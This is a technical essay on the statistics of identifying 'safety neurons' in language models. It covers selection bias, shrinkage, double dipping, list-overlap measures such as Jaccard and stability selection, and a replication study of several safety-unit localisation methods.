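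Adaptive shrinkage, which Stephens (2016) introduced in *False discovery rates*, models the true effects as a mixture of a spike at zero and many zero-centred normal distributions, from very narrow to very wide, and estimates the weight of each from the data. Its main assumption is that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, so small effects are more common than large ones. The software took about 20 seconds for 100,000 effects, and its running time grows in proportion to their number, so a million units should take a few minutes.

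Adaptive shrinkage can also shrink effects too much. Stephens reports that versions built from uniform instead of normal distributions often make the tail slightly too short. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the choice between flexible priors has measurable consequences. A researcher whose argument depends on the size of a few top effects should therefore report them under more than one prior.

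The method also gives each unit a local false sign rate, the probability that its estimated effect has the wrong sign. This rate is still informative when harmful and harmless prompts differ on almost every neuron. In the normal model with 200 prompts per class, a unit with an observed $d$ of 0.15 has about a 9 percent chance of actually being more active on harmless prompts.

### When the top units move together

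These methods assume that the units' errors are independent, and *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes this assumption in Efron's correction. Errors for neurons in the same layer are probably dependent, which can make the spread across units, and therefore the estimate of $\tau$, too high or too low.

Forde and colleagues found an extreme case in type 2 diabetes. They split data from UK Biobank, a large health study, into halves, looked for genetic variants associated with the disease in each half and re-estimated their effects in the other. In one of the two searches, 31 variants passed the genome-wide threshold, but they were so strongly correlated that they amounted to very few independent signals. About 94 percent of them had larger effects in the other half, the opposite of the winner's curse, and every correction method made the estimates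 less accurate. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on these corrections. A list of 1,000 safety neurons might contain fewer than 30 independent signals if most of the neurons respond to the same few features of the prompts.

### Raw differences, t statistics and moderated variances

Ranking by raw mean difference, as Meng and colleagues do in *SEAL*, favours noisy units, sometimes over units with a real effect. For example, if one unit has a standard deviation of 5 and no true difference, and another has a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference of 0.3, the first will have the larger mean difference about 28 percent of the time with 200 prompts per class.

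The raw scale is also partly arbitrary. In the MLP formula given earlier, doubling one neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and halving its output vector in $W_{\text{down}}$ doesn't change the model's behaviour. But it doubles the neuron's activations and therefore its mean difference, which could move the neuron into the top $k$ even though its standardized effect stays the same.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) recognizes part of the problem, that a single harmful prompt can give a neuron a large mean difference, and adds a second rule based on $d$. A neuron qualifies if its mean difference is more than 2 standard deviations above the average for its layer, or if its $d$ exceeds 1.0. But because passing either rule is enough, a neuron that passes the first because of one prompt is still selected. Unit B in the toy case had a $d$ of 0.8 and would fail the second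 rule, yet in a larger layer it could still pass the first. Requiring neurons to pass both rules would have fixed this. The paper's experiments also give little evidence that its neurons are the best choice. Editing them in Llama-3.2-1B cut the attack success rate from 28.3 to 17.5 percent, while editing neurons chosen by a probe cut it to 14.9 percent.

Ranking by t statistic has the opposite bias, toward units with tiny but steady differences. When every unit has the same 200 prompts per class, t is 10 times $d$, so t and $d$ rank the units identically. A unit that barely activates, with a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, has a $d$ of 1 and outranks a unit with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, whose $d$ is 0.5. The first unit distinguishes the prompts better but may barely affect the layer's output. To measure that effect, a researcher can multiply a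 neuron's raw mean difference by the length of its output vector. The rescaling described above doesn't change this product either.

With few prompts, some units look steady only by luck. Gene-expression researchers face this constantly, because they often have just a handful of samples per condition, and Stephens says the estimated standard errors can then be "horribly variable". Their routine remedy is to moderate the variances, which means shrinking each unit's variance toward a typical value $s_0^2$ before calculating the test statistic:

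$$\tilde s_i^{\,2} = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + \nu s_i^2}{\nu_0 + \nu}$$

Here $\nu$ is the degrees of freedom of the unit's own variance estimate, and $\nu_0$, estimated from all the units, sets the weight of the typical value. Suppose $s_0$ is 1, $\nu_0$ is 4, and a unit has a mean difference of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $d$ is 0.8. Moderation lowers $d$ to 0.51 with three prompts per class, but only to 0.79 with 200 per class.

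Moderation is therefore mainly useful for small samples, and large pools written from a few templates count as small. Averaging within each of ten templates per side, for example, leaves only 18 degrees of freedom for each variance. Moderation also assumes that units have broadly similar variances, which is doubtful for neurons in different layers, so $s_0$ should probably be separate for each layer. *Empirical Bayes estimation of normal means* (2019) recommends moderating the standard errors before shrinking the effects. In its simulations, skipping moderation often led to serious underestimates of the share of genes with no effect.

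### Shrinkage seldom changes the list

If every unit has the same standard error, the normal model multiplies every estimate by the same number, so the ranking, including the top 1,000, doesn't change. Heavier-tailed priors change the estimates by different proportions, but with equal standard errors a higher observed effect still gives a higher corrected one. Shrinkage therefore corrects the estimated effect sizes but doesn't change which units are selected. It also doesn't show whether a different sample of prompts would have selected different units.

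Shrinkage can reorder units when their standard errors differ. Suppose unit F has an observed $d$ of 0.7 but responds strongly to the wording of templates, so its standard error is 0.26. Unit G has an observed $d$ of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.1. With $\tau$ at 0.2, F's estimate shrinks to 0.26 and G's to 0.48, so G now ranks above F.

This reordering also depends on the assumption that units with larger standard errors don't have larger true effects. Stephens shows that if true effects grow in proportion to the standard errors, adaptive shrinkage ranks units exactly as their p-values do. Raw activations could easily be close to this case, since a neuron with a larger scale has both larger differences and larger errors. Standardizing the activations first removes the dependence on scale.

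### Double dipping

The worst overestimates come from using the same data to choose units and to show how well they work. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, and gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find no overall change in firing after a manipulation, so they split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The less active neurons then seem to increase their firing and the more active ones to decrease it. Random variation alone would produce this pattern, because some neurons had unusually low or high activity in the first measurement only by chance.

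Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about effect sizes inflated by selection. A scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. Some researchers selected the voxels whose activity correlated most strongly with a trait, such as a personality score, and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. With 20 people and 50,000 voxels of pure noise, about 50 voxels would pass a threshold of p < 0.001, each with a correlation of at least 0.68 in absolute value. *The Failure of Blobology*, a polemical history of the field, recounts how Ed Vul, then a student, and others noticed suspiciously high correlations, including one between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room.

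Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned more broadly about selecting and testing regions on the same data. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, cites this warning as the reason for analysing connections across the whole brain instead of only between regions that had been more active. The networks it found included almost none of the more active regions, so preselecting those regions would have produced very different results.

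Double dipping can be unintentional. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first.

A search over a million units is even more vulnerable to this inflation. If none of the units truly differed between the classes and their errors were independent, the top 1,000 would still have an average observed $d$ of 0.34 with 200 prompts per class. Summing their activations would give a score that separates the two classes by more than 10 standard deviations, enough to classify all 400 prompts correctly. On new prompts, the same score would do no better than chance. A plot showing that selected neurons separate the prompts used to select them is therefore no evidence that the neurons differ between the classes. Cross-validating a classifier doesn't fix this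 if the researcher first selected the units using all the prompts, because the selection has to be repeated within each fold using only its training prompts.

In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues train the detector on the same prompts they used to select its neurons, so its accuracy on those prompts would be weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. They avoid double dipping by evaluating the defence on attacks built from AdvBench, although AdvBench closely resembles the HarmBench prompts used for selection.

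### Re-estimating on a confirmation set

The simplest way to correct for the winner's curse is to measure the selected units again on a confirmation set. The new errors are independent of the old ones, so they are as likely to be negative as positive, and this requires no assumption about $\tau$ or the shape of the prior. But the researcher must report every selected unit, because keeping only those that did best on the confirmation set would reintroduce the winner's curse.

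Splitting 200 prompts per class into selection and confirmation halves leaves only 100 for selection, which lowers the average true $d$ of the top 1,000 units from 0.61 to 0.55 in the normal model. Each estimate from the confirmation half has a standard error of 0.14, compared with an uncertainty of 0.09 for shrinkage using all the prompts. Shrinkage is therefore more accurate if its assumptions hold, but a confirmation set is safer if they don't. Prompts are much easier to obtain than patients, so interpretability researchers have less reason than geneticists to skip confirmation.

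Resampling is a compromise for small pools. *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis* describes a bootstrap method that would carry over directly:

1. Draw a random sample of the prompts with replacement, keeping prompts from the same template together.
2. Repeat the whole selection on that sample.
3. Estimate each selected unit's effect twice, on the sample and on the prompts left out of it.
4. Repeat many times, and use the average gap between the two estimates to correct the original one.

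Forde and colleagues tested a faster version that uses only the estimates and their standard errors. For body mass index and height, it reduced the mean squared error of the significant variants' effect estimates by about 40 percent on average. Methods that correct each variant separately, using only the fact that it passed the threshold, often did worse than no correction.

Shrinkage and confirmation together can also distinguish the winner's curse from problems with the prompts. Suppose the selected units have an average $d$ of 0.76, and shrinkage predicts 0.61 on new prompts. If fresh prompts from the same sources give about 0.6, the shrinkage model fits and sampling error explains the drop. If prompts from a different source then give 0.2, the winner's curse can't explain the further drop, and many of the units were probably responding to something particular to the original collections.

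## Measuring how far two selected sets agree

To test whether a search selects the same units on new prompts, a researcher has to repeat it and count how many units are selected again. The count depends on how many units each search keeps, how many lists the researcher compares and where the new prompts come from, so two equally stable methods can produce very different figures.

### Overlap and chance

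The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union (IoU). For two sets $A$ and $B$, it is the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 1,000 units have 500 in common, they contain 1,500 distinct units in total, and their Jaccard index is 500/1,500, or 0.33. Some papers instead report the share of each list that also appears in the other, which is 50 percent here. For lists of equal length, a share $s$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $s/(2-s)$.

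Random sets overlap by chance. If two random sets each contain a proportion $a$ of the model's units, their expected Jaccard index is about $a/(2-a)$, which is 0.005 for sets of 1 percent and 0.18 for sets of 30 percent. Jaccard indices computed at different set sizes are therefore not comparable.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. Two random sets of $k$ units from a model with $m$ units have $k^2/m$ units in common on average. If the real sets have $r$ in common, the corrected index is

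$$I = \frac{r - k^2/m}{k - k^2/m}$$

The chance-corrected index equals 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. A Jaccard index of 0.30 corresponds to a chance-corrected value of 0.46 if each set holds 1 percent of the units, but 0.23 if each holds 30 percent.

The correction assumes that chance could pick any unit in the model, so it underestimates chance overlap if both searches favour the same layers. If two searches in Llama-2-7B each selected 20,000 neurons at random from the same five layers, their Jaccard index would be about 0.22 and their Kuncheva index about 0.33, even though they agree only on the layers. A better estimate of chance overlap multiplies the two sets' counts in each layer, divides by the layer's size, and sums the results across layers. This sum replaces $k^2/m$.

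### Why units near the cut-off come and go

Top-k selection turns a continuous score into a yes or no, and many units score close to the cutoff. In the normal model from the previous section, true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and errors are independent. Under that model, with 200 prompts per class, a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B needs an observed $d$ of about 0.69 to reach the top 1,000. Roughly 800 of the 1,000 selected neurons are less than one standard error above that cutoff, and another 3,100 neurons are less than one standard error below it, so new prompts would move many of them across.

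The table shows how much of the top 1,000 would come back in a second, independent sample of the same size.

| Prompts per class | Share of the top 1,000 that comes back | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.07 |
| 200 | 26% | 0.15 |
| 800 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 81% | 0.68 |

With 200 prompts per class, about three quarters of the list would change, even though the selected neurons have an average true $d$ of 0.61. Low overlap can therefore occur when thousands of other neurons are nearly as good as the selected ones, as well as when the selected ones are noise. In the first case, the data give little reason to single out these 1,000.

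High overlap can also mislead. If the harmful and harmless prompts came from unrelated collections and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1, then 200 prompts per class would be enough for a repeat selection to recover 81 percent of the list. A badly confounded contrast could therefore look far more reproducible than a carefully matched one.

### Gene lists for breast cancer

Cancer researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted how breast cancer patients would fare. The lists predicted well but shared very few genes. One contained 456 genes and another 231, and only 17 were on both.

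Different patients, equipment and methods could have explained that. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled these out by applying one method to one dataset of 96 patients. The top 70 genes still changed a great deal with the choice of patients. They give three reasons: many genes were correlated with survival (1,234 of 5,852 at a false discovery rate of 10 percent), the correlations differed little from one another, and they varied strongly between groups of patients. With a sample of 77 patients, the typical error in a correlation was about 0.1, while the significant genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Seven other groups of 70 genes, ranked between 71st and 770th, predicted outcomes as well as the top 70 did.

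*Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany, 2006) then calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients before two lists typically shared half their genes. Its model is close to the one behind the table above, with normally distributed true correlations and independent errors.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, checked this forecast by pooling eight datasets into one of 1,372 samples. Kim repeatedly drew samples of a fixed size and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival. The lists overlapped by an average of 1.3 percent with 100 samples and 16.6 percent with 600. Kim considers the result for 600 in good agreement with the forecast of 20 percent for 500 to 800. But two random draws of 600 from 1,372 share about 260 samples, so lists from studies of that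 size with no samples in common would probably overlap less.

Kim also found that predictions were much more stable than gene lists. Classifiers trained on different sets of 300 samples agreed on about 95 percent of patients, though the average error rate was at least about 35 percent at every sample size. A detector built from safety units might likewise give consistent answers even if its list of units changes with every sample, but the list itself must be stable to support a claim about which units matter.

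### Comparing more than two sets

With several lists, a researcher can average the Jaccard index over all pairs, or divide the number of units in every list by the number in at least one. The second calculation is much harsher. Suppose a search selects each unit in a fixed set with probability 0.9 and never selects any other. Two lists then have 81 percent of the fixed set in common and cover 99 percent of it between them:

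$$J_2 = \frac{0.9^2}{1 - 0.1^2} = 0.82$$

For ten lists the corresponding figure is

$$J_{10} = \frac{0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.1^{10}} = 0.35$$

For twenty, it is 0.12. The search is equally reliable in all three cases. The calculation assumes that each unit has the same probability, that its selection in one sample doesn't affect its selection in another, and that the set is large enough for the averages to be good approximations.

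Lists that share a stable core of units but differ in the rest can produce similar figures. In the second and third rows below, every list contains the same core, and each list's remaining units appear in no other list.

| Pattern of selection | Two lists | Ten lists |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit in a fixed set has probability 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Core of 90% of each list, the rest always new | 0.82 | 0.47 |
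| Core of 84.3% of each list, the rest always new | 0.73 | 0.35 |

If a paper reports only one of the two figures, readers can't tell these patterns apart, and even both may not be enough. Suppose the ten lists cover 1,000 units, 350 of them are in every list, and each of the others is missing from one or two. The average pair then agrees at 0.82 and all ten lists at 0.35, as in the first row. This could happen if each sample of prompts lacked a different topic and some units responded only to that topic. A histogram of how many lists each unit appears in is more informative than either figure.

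*Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists* reports a many-list figure for ten selection methods, each applied to the same nine datasets. On average, only 21.6 percent of the top 100 genes were on all ten lists. Because the methods varied while the data stayed fixed, this figure reflects the choice of score rather than sampling error.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures and found that none had all five properties they considered desirable. The Jaccard index lacked only the correction for chance. They propose a measure based on how often each unit is selected. If $f_i$ is the share of the $M$ lists that contain unit $i$, and $\bar k$ is the average length of a list, then

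$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m} \dfrac{M}{M-1}\, f_i(1-f_i)}{\dfrac{\bar k}{m}\left(1-\dfrac{\bar k}{m}\right)}$$

The numerator is the average variance of a unit's selection across lists, and the denominator is its expected value if every list were random. A unit that is always or never selected adds nothing to the numerator. When all lists have the same length, the result equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of lists. The formula also works for methods that return lists of varying length, such as a significance test.

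Adding more lists doesn't lower this measure. In the example with probability 0.9, it is about 0.9 for two lists or for ten, provided the fixed set is a small part of the model. It is also about 0.9 when 90 percent of each list is a fixed core and the rest is always new. The histogram is still needed to tell these two cases apart.

Nogueira and colleagues call values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent, on a scale borrowed from studies of agreement between raters. For small sets, 0.75 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.6. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tentatively suggest a higher standard, an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.8.

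### Making repeated samples from one pool

A researcher with only one pool of prompts has to draw repeated samples from it. Splitting the pool in half gives two samples with no prompts in common, but each search then has half the data. In the normal model, the two halves of a pool of 200 prompts per class would share 13 percent of their top 1,000 units, while two new samples of 200 prompts per class would share 26 percent.

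Larger subsets have the opposite problem, because they overlap. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew groups of 77 from their 96 patients, any two groups shared at least 58 patients, and their lists of 70 genes had an average of 33.7 in common. When they drew groups with replacement, so that a patient could appear more than once, the average fell to 12.2.

To make a bootstrap resample, the researcher draws $n$ times with replacement from a pool of $n$ prompts, so the same prompt can come up more than once. The probability that a particular prompt never comes up is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 37 percent for large $n$. A resample therefore contains, on average, about 63 percent of the distinct prompts, or about 127 from a pool of 200 harmful prompts.

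Bootstrap resampling can make a method look less stable than it is. Resampling roughly doubles the sampling error already present in the original pool's averages, in terms of variance, so a resample's averages are about as inaccurate as averages from half as many fresh prompts. The problem may be worse for a probe, which learns little from a repeated prompt. Méloux and colleagues found less agreement between bootstrap resamples than between new datasets when they searched for circuits, which are connected parts of a model that carry out a task.

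But all the resamples also share the original pool's error, which makes their lists more alike. For top-k selection by $d$ in the normal model, this effect slightly outweighs the other, and two bootstrap lists would share about 31 percent of their units, compared with 26 percent for lists from fresh samples. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the method, and fresh prompts are better if the researcher can get them.

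Running more resamples doesn't make up for a small pool of prompts. The confidence interval that Nogueira and colleagues give for their measure narrows as the number of lists grows, and a researcher can generate thousands of bootstrap lists from 50 prompts. The resulting narrow interval would precisely describe how the search behaves on those 50 prompts, but not how it would behave on others.

### Selection probability and stability selection

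Unlike an overlap index, which describes a whole list, the selection probability describes a single unit. It is the share of repeated prompt samples in which the search selects that unit. In the normal model with 200 prompts per class, a neuron's chance of reaching the top 1,000 is 17 percent if its true $d$ is 0.6, 52 percent if it is 0.7, and 85 percent if it is 0.8. These probabilities apply to one sample size and one value of $k$, so any report of them should state both.

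Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use selection probabilities to choose the final list:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the search on that half and keep $q$ units.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the units that the search selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves.

They illustrate the method with 115 samples of a vitamin-producing bacterium and the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. A standard regression method, tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection probability instead, four of the six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one. When they also added random variation to the regression, all six ranked above every shuffled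 gene.

The method comes with an upper bound on the expected number of false selections, $V$:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,m}$$

Stability selection bounds the expected number of false selections by $q^2/((2\pi - 1)m)$, where $q$ is the number of units selected in each half of the prompts, $m$ is the number of candidate units, and $\pi$ is the fraction of halves in which a unit must be selected to be kept. For $q$ = 1,000, $\pi$ = 0.9 and the 1,060,864 candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, the bound is about 1.2. The derivation uses pairs of halves with no prompts in common. If a search selects a noise unit with probability $q/m$ in one half, it selects that unit in both with probability $(q/m)^2$. Summed over $m$ units, this gives $q^2/m$, or about 0.94 expected double selections per pair. A unit selected in 90 percent of all the halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80 percent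 of the pairs, since $2\pi - 1$ = 0.8. The chance that a noise unit does so is at most its average rate of double selection divided by 0.8, so the bound is 0.94 divided by 0.8, or about 1.2.

The bound requires the prompts to be independent, so a researcher who built them from templates should split the templates rather than the individual prompts. Each sample must contain half the data, a condition that *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes as essential to the proof. The threshold $\pi$ must also be above one half, and the search must be no worse than random guessing.

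The strictest condition is that the noise units be exchangeable, which implies that the search is equally likely to select any of them. Neurons probably don't meet this condition. For example, ranking by raw mean difference favours neurons with large variances. If the search effectively chose only among the noisiest 1 percent of neurons, $m$ would be about 10,600 and the bound would rise from 1.2 to about 118. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not meet the condition, although the bound performed well in their numerical examples.

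Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, do not assume exchangeability. They always draw the halves in complementary pairs, and they bound the number of units with a low selection probability instead of the number of noise units. The expected number of units on the final list whose selection probability in a half-sample is at most $\theta$ is no more than $\theta/(2\pi-1)$ times the expected number of such units that a single half-sample search selects. In their example, a search selects 50 of 1,000 variables, $\theta$ is the average selection probability of 0.05, and $\pi$ is 0.6. The final list then contains, on average, at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single search does. The guarantee holds even for a single pair of halves. However, it limits only units that the search is unlikely to select, and such units may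 still have real effects.

Stability selection can greatly shorten a list. In the normal model with 200 prompts per class and $q$ = 1,000, about 37 neurons would reach a threshold of 0.9. About 230 would reach 0.6, where the bound on false selections is 4.7. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results, but such similarity is unlikely when thousands of neurons have nearly equal scores.

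The method also can't correct for a bad contrast. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) emphasizes that the method's success depends on the quality of the underlying ranking. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, a neuron that responds strongly to length will have a selection probability close to 1.

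## Do the same units come back with new prompts?

Hardly anyone seems to have repeated a harmful-minus-harmless contrast on new prompts and published how many of the same neurons were selected again. In the closest large study, Li and colleagues applied four published methods for locating safety-relevant units to several datasets of harmful requests, usually ten. The selected sets overlapped considerably, but much less after the researchers removed units that the methods also select for ordinary instructions.

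### Four methods and ten datasets

The methods select different things:

- SNIP and Wanda are two scores for individual weights, which together count as one method. SNIP estimates how much the model's loss on refusals depends on a weight, and Wanda how much the layer's output does.
- SafeNeuron is the neuron-level method of Zhao and colleagues (2025).
- NLSR trains a small set of add-on weights, known as LoRA matrices, to make the model safer, and keeps the largest 20 percent of their entries.
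- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

For the first three methods, Li's team selected units using the original paper's dataset and nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions with answers. They also ran each method on ordinary instructions to find "utility" units, and removed these from all ten sets of selected units. The overlap figures below are Jaccard indices for all ten sets at once.

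| Method | Prompts per dataset | Overlap of ten sets | After removing utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges cover four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the SNIP overlap rises from 0.29 when each set holds the top 1 percent of weights to 0.42 when it holds the top 9 percent. A likely reason is that a larger share of the selected weights lie close to the cut-off when it is stricter. Chance can't explain the rise, because ten random sets of either size would have almost nothing in common.

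Wanda may look more stable than SNIP because part of its score doesn't depend on the prompts. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and only the input changes with the prompts.

The very low NLSR figure for Mistral-7B is hard to interpret. LoRA represents a change to a weight matrix as a product of two small matrices, $BA$, and for any invertible matrix $R$

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

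Two training runs could therefore make the same change to the model with different entries in $B$ and $A$. An overlap of 0.01 between entries doesn't prove that the ten datasets changed the model in different ways.

For SNIP and Wanda, the researchers also redrew the original paper's dataset five times, and the overlap barely changed (its standard deviation was at most 0.01). But they kept the other nine datasets the same, so this is little evidence of how much the overlap would vary with ten new ones.

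### What an overlap of 0.48 to 0.62 means

Li and colleagues call these overlaps low to moderate and compare them with an ideal of 1, which is a harsh standard for ten sets. If every unit in a fixed set has the same selection probability and each search is independent, the ten-set figures translate as follows.

| Method | Overlap of ten sets | Selection probability | Overlap of two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
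| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.89–0.94 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.87–0.91 |
| SafeNeuron without utility units | 0.14–0.19 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.70–0.73 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

On this reading, the overlap between two SafeNeuron sets would be well above 0.8, the minimum average pairwise overlap that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest. Removing utility units would bring it below that minimum.

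The data don't fit the assumption of equal probabilities, which implies that every pair of datasets should overlap about equally. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after utility units were removed, each pair that included the original dataset overlapped by at least 0.10 less than any other pair. The conversion gives a rough idea of scale, but not a selection probability for any particular neuron.

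### Adding the datasets one at a time

Li's team also recorded how the SafeNeuron overlap in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell as they added datasets, again without utility units. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, the last sample lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, as if the overlap were converging. When they added the original dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7 percent. The final overlap was 0.19 in either order. With equal selection probabilities, the last dataset would have lowered the overlap by about 15 percent in either order.

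These two percentages also set a minimum for how many of the shared neurons were selected again. Adding a dataset cannot reduce the number of neurons that appear in at least one set, so the number that appear in every set must have fallen by no greater a percentage than the overlap did. Therefore, at least 96.7 percent of the neurons common to the first nine datasets were selected again with the last PKU-SafeRLHF sample, and at least 76 percent of those common to all nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples were also selected with the original dataset. New prompts do seem to select a core of the same neurons, most of which were selected even when the prompts came from a different source.

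The core is small compared with all the neurons the searches selected. Working backwards from 0.19 gives an overlap of only about 0.25 among the neuron sets from the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, even though an embedding model rated the samples as nearly identical in meaning. So most of the disagreement was present before the original dataset was added. An overlap of 0.25 across nine sets could mean that two sets typically overlap by 0.75, if all neurons are equally likely to return, or by 0.60, if a fixed core always returns and the rest are always new.

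The change of source still matters, but the evidence comes from only one outside dataset. Testing ten datasets from ten sources would show whether that one was unusual.

SafeNeuron's results also conflict with earlier evidence of stability. A neuron enters a SafeNeuron set only if it matters for every query, so the neurons common to all ten sets are those the method would have selected from all 2,000 queries at once. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the number of queries from 200 to 800 removed only 15 of 2,329 neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the new datasets had given similar results, two sets from 200 queries each would have overlapped by about 0.99, and ten sets by well over 0.9. The ten sets for this model actually overlapped by 0.58, before any utility units were removed. Perhaps the earlier queries were more alike, or perhaps selecting a fixed number of neurons, as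 the released code does, gives different results from applying the published threshold.

### Most of the shared neurons are not specific to safety

The drop from 0.58 to 0.19 makes it possible to work out how many of the shared neurons were utility neurons. If the ten-set overlap is $I$ before the removal and $I'$ after it, the share of the common neurons that the removal took away is at least

$$\frac{I - I'}{I\,(1 - I')}$$

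The minimum applies when every utility neuron in the ten sets was common to all of them. It is 0.39 / (0.58 × 0.81), or 83 percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and between 82 and 88 percent for the other three models. So most of the neurons that SafeNeuron finds most reliably also matter for ordinary instructions, as one would expect of a score that uses no harmless prompts.

*Who Transfers Safety?* reports a similar result for attention neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The most important 3 percent of neurons in each layer on harmful queries overlapped by more than 90 percent with the most important 3 percent on normal queries.

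Overlap also falls after the removal for a less interesting reason. Utility units probably score high on any prompt, so removing them leaves units nearer the cut-off. Suppose a search returns 1,000 units, of which 900 are utility units, and a search with new prompts replaces 50 of the other 100. The two full lists share 950 units and have a Jaccard index of 0.90. Without the utility units, the lists share 50 of 150 distinct units, and the index is 0.33. The search is as stable as before, but all the units that changed are among those that researchers want to call safety-specific.

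None of the four methods ranks units by a plain mean difference, so it isn't obvious how these results apply to one. A mean difference cancels activity common to harmful and harmless prompts before the ranking. This avoids subtracting one cut-off list from another, which could make the selection more stable. But general-purpose units may then no longer keep the overlap high, so the figures without utility units are probably the better comparison, though a loose one.

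### One kind of harm at a time

To vary the content more, Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. They made five for SNIP and Wanda and twelve for SafeNeuron, then tested whether datasets with similar meanings produced similar sets of units. With utility units removed, the correlation between similarity of meaning and overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

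Differences in the mix of harmful topics can explain a correlation like the first. Suppose a unit's activation is higher by 3 on cybercrime prompts than on harmless ones, and no higher on other harmful prompts. Its mean difference is 0.3 if a tenth of the harmful prompts concern cybercrime, 0.9 if three tenths do, and 3 if all of them do. The unit could therefore be near the top of one list and absent from another even without sampling error.

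The p-values make the evidence for the correlation look stronger than it is, because they treat the pairs of datasets as independent. Five datasets make ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them. For SNIP in Llama-2-13B-Chat, the paper reports a correlation of 0.68 with a p-value of 0.03, which is the value for ten independent pairs. A permutation test that shuffles the dataset names would be fairer.

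Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron depends less on the meaning of the queries and more on the model's internal patterns. That may be right, but a weak correlation would also appear if chance caused much of the difference between SafeNeuron's sets.

### The layer-level method

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first replicated. In that stage, the researcher compares activations layer by layer, both between two harmless queries and between a harmless and a harmful one. In the middle layers, the harmless-harmful pair starts to look less alike than the harmless pair. Li's team found this pattern in all four models they tested, with the original harmful queries and with nine new samples.

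The second stage is meant to find exactly where the safety layers end. The researcher multiplies the weights of a range of layers by a constant, extends the range one layer at a time, and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model refuses. The count should reach its highest or lowest point, depending on the constant, when the range is right. Li's team could not reproduce the original counts. This might be partly because the code for recognizing refusals was unavailable, so they used keywords and a GPT-4 judge instead.

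The team used the same judge for all three datasets in that comparison, though, so the choice of judge doesn't explain why the location changed with the prompts. In Llama-2, the new datasets produced several peaks, and the peaks across datasets fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. In Phi-3, the new datasets showed no clear minimum. The broad claim that harmful and harmless queries separate in the middle layers therefore held up much better than the claim that a particular run of layers carries safety.

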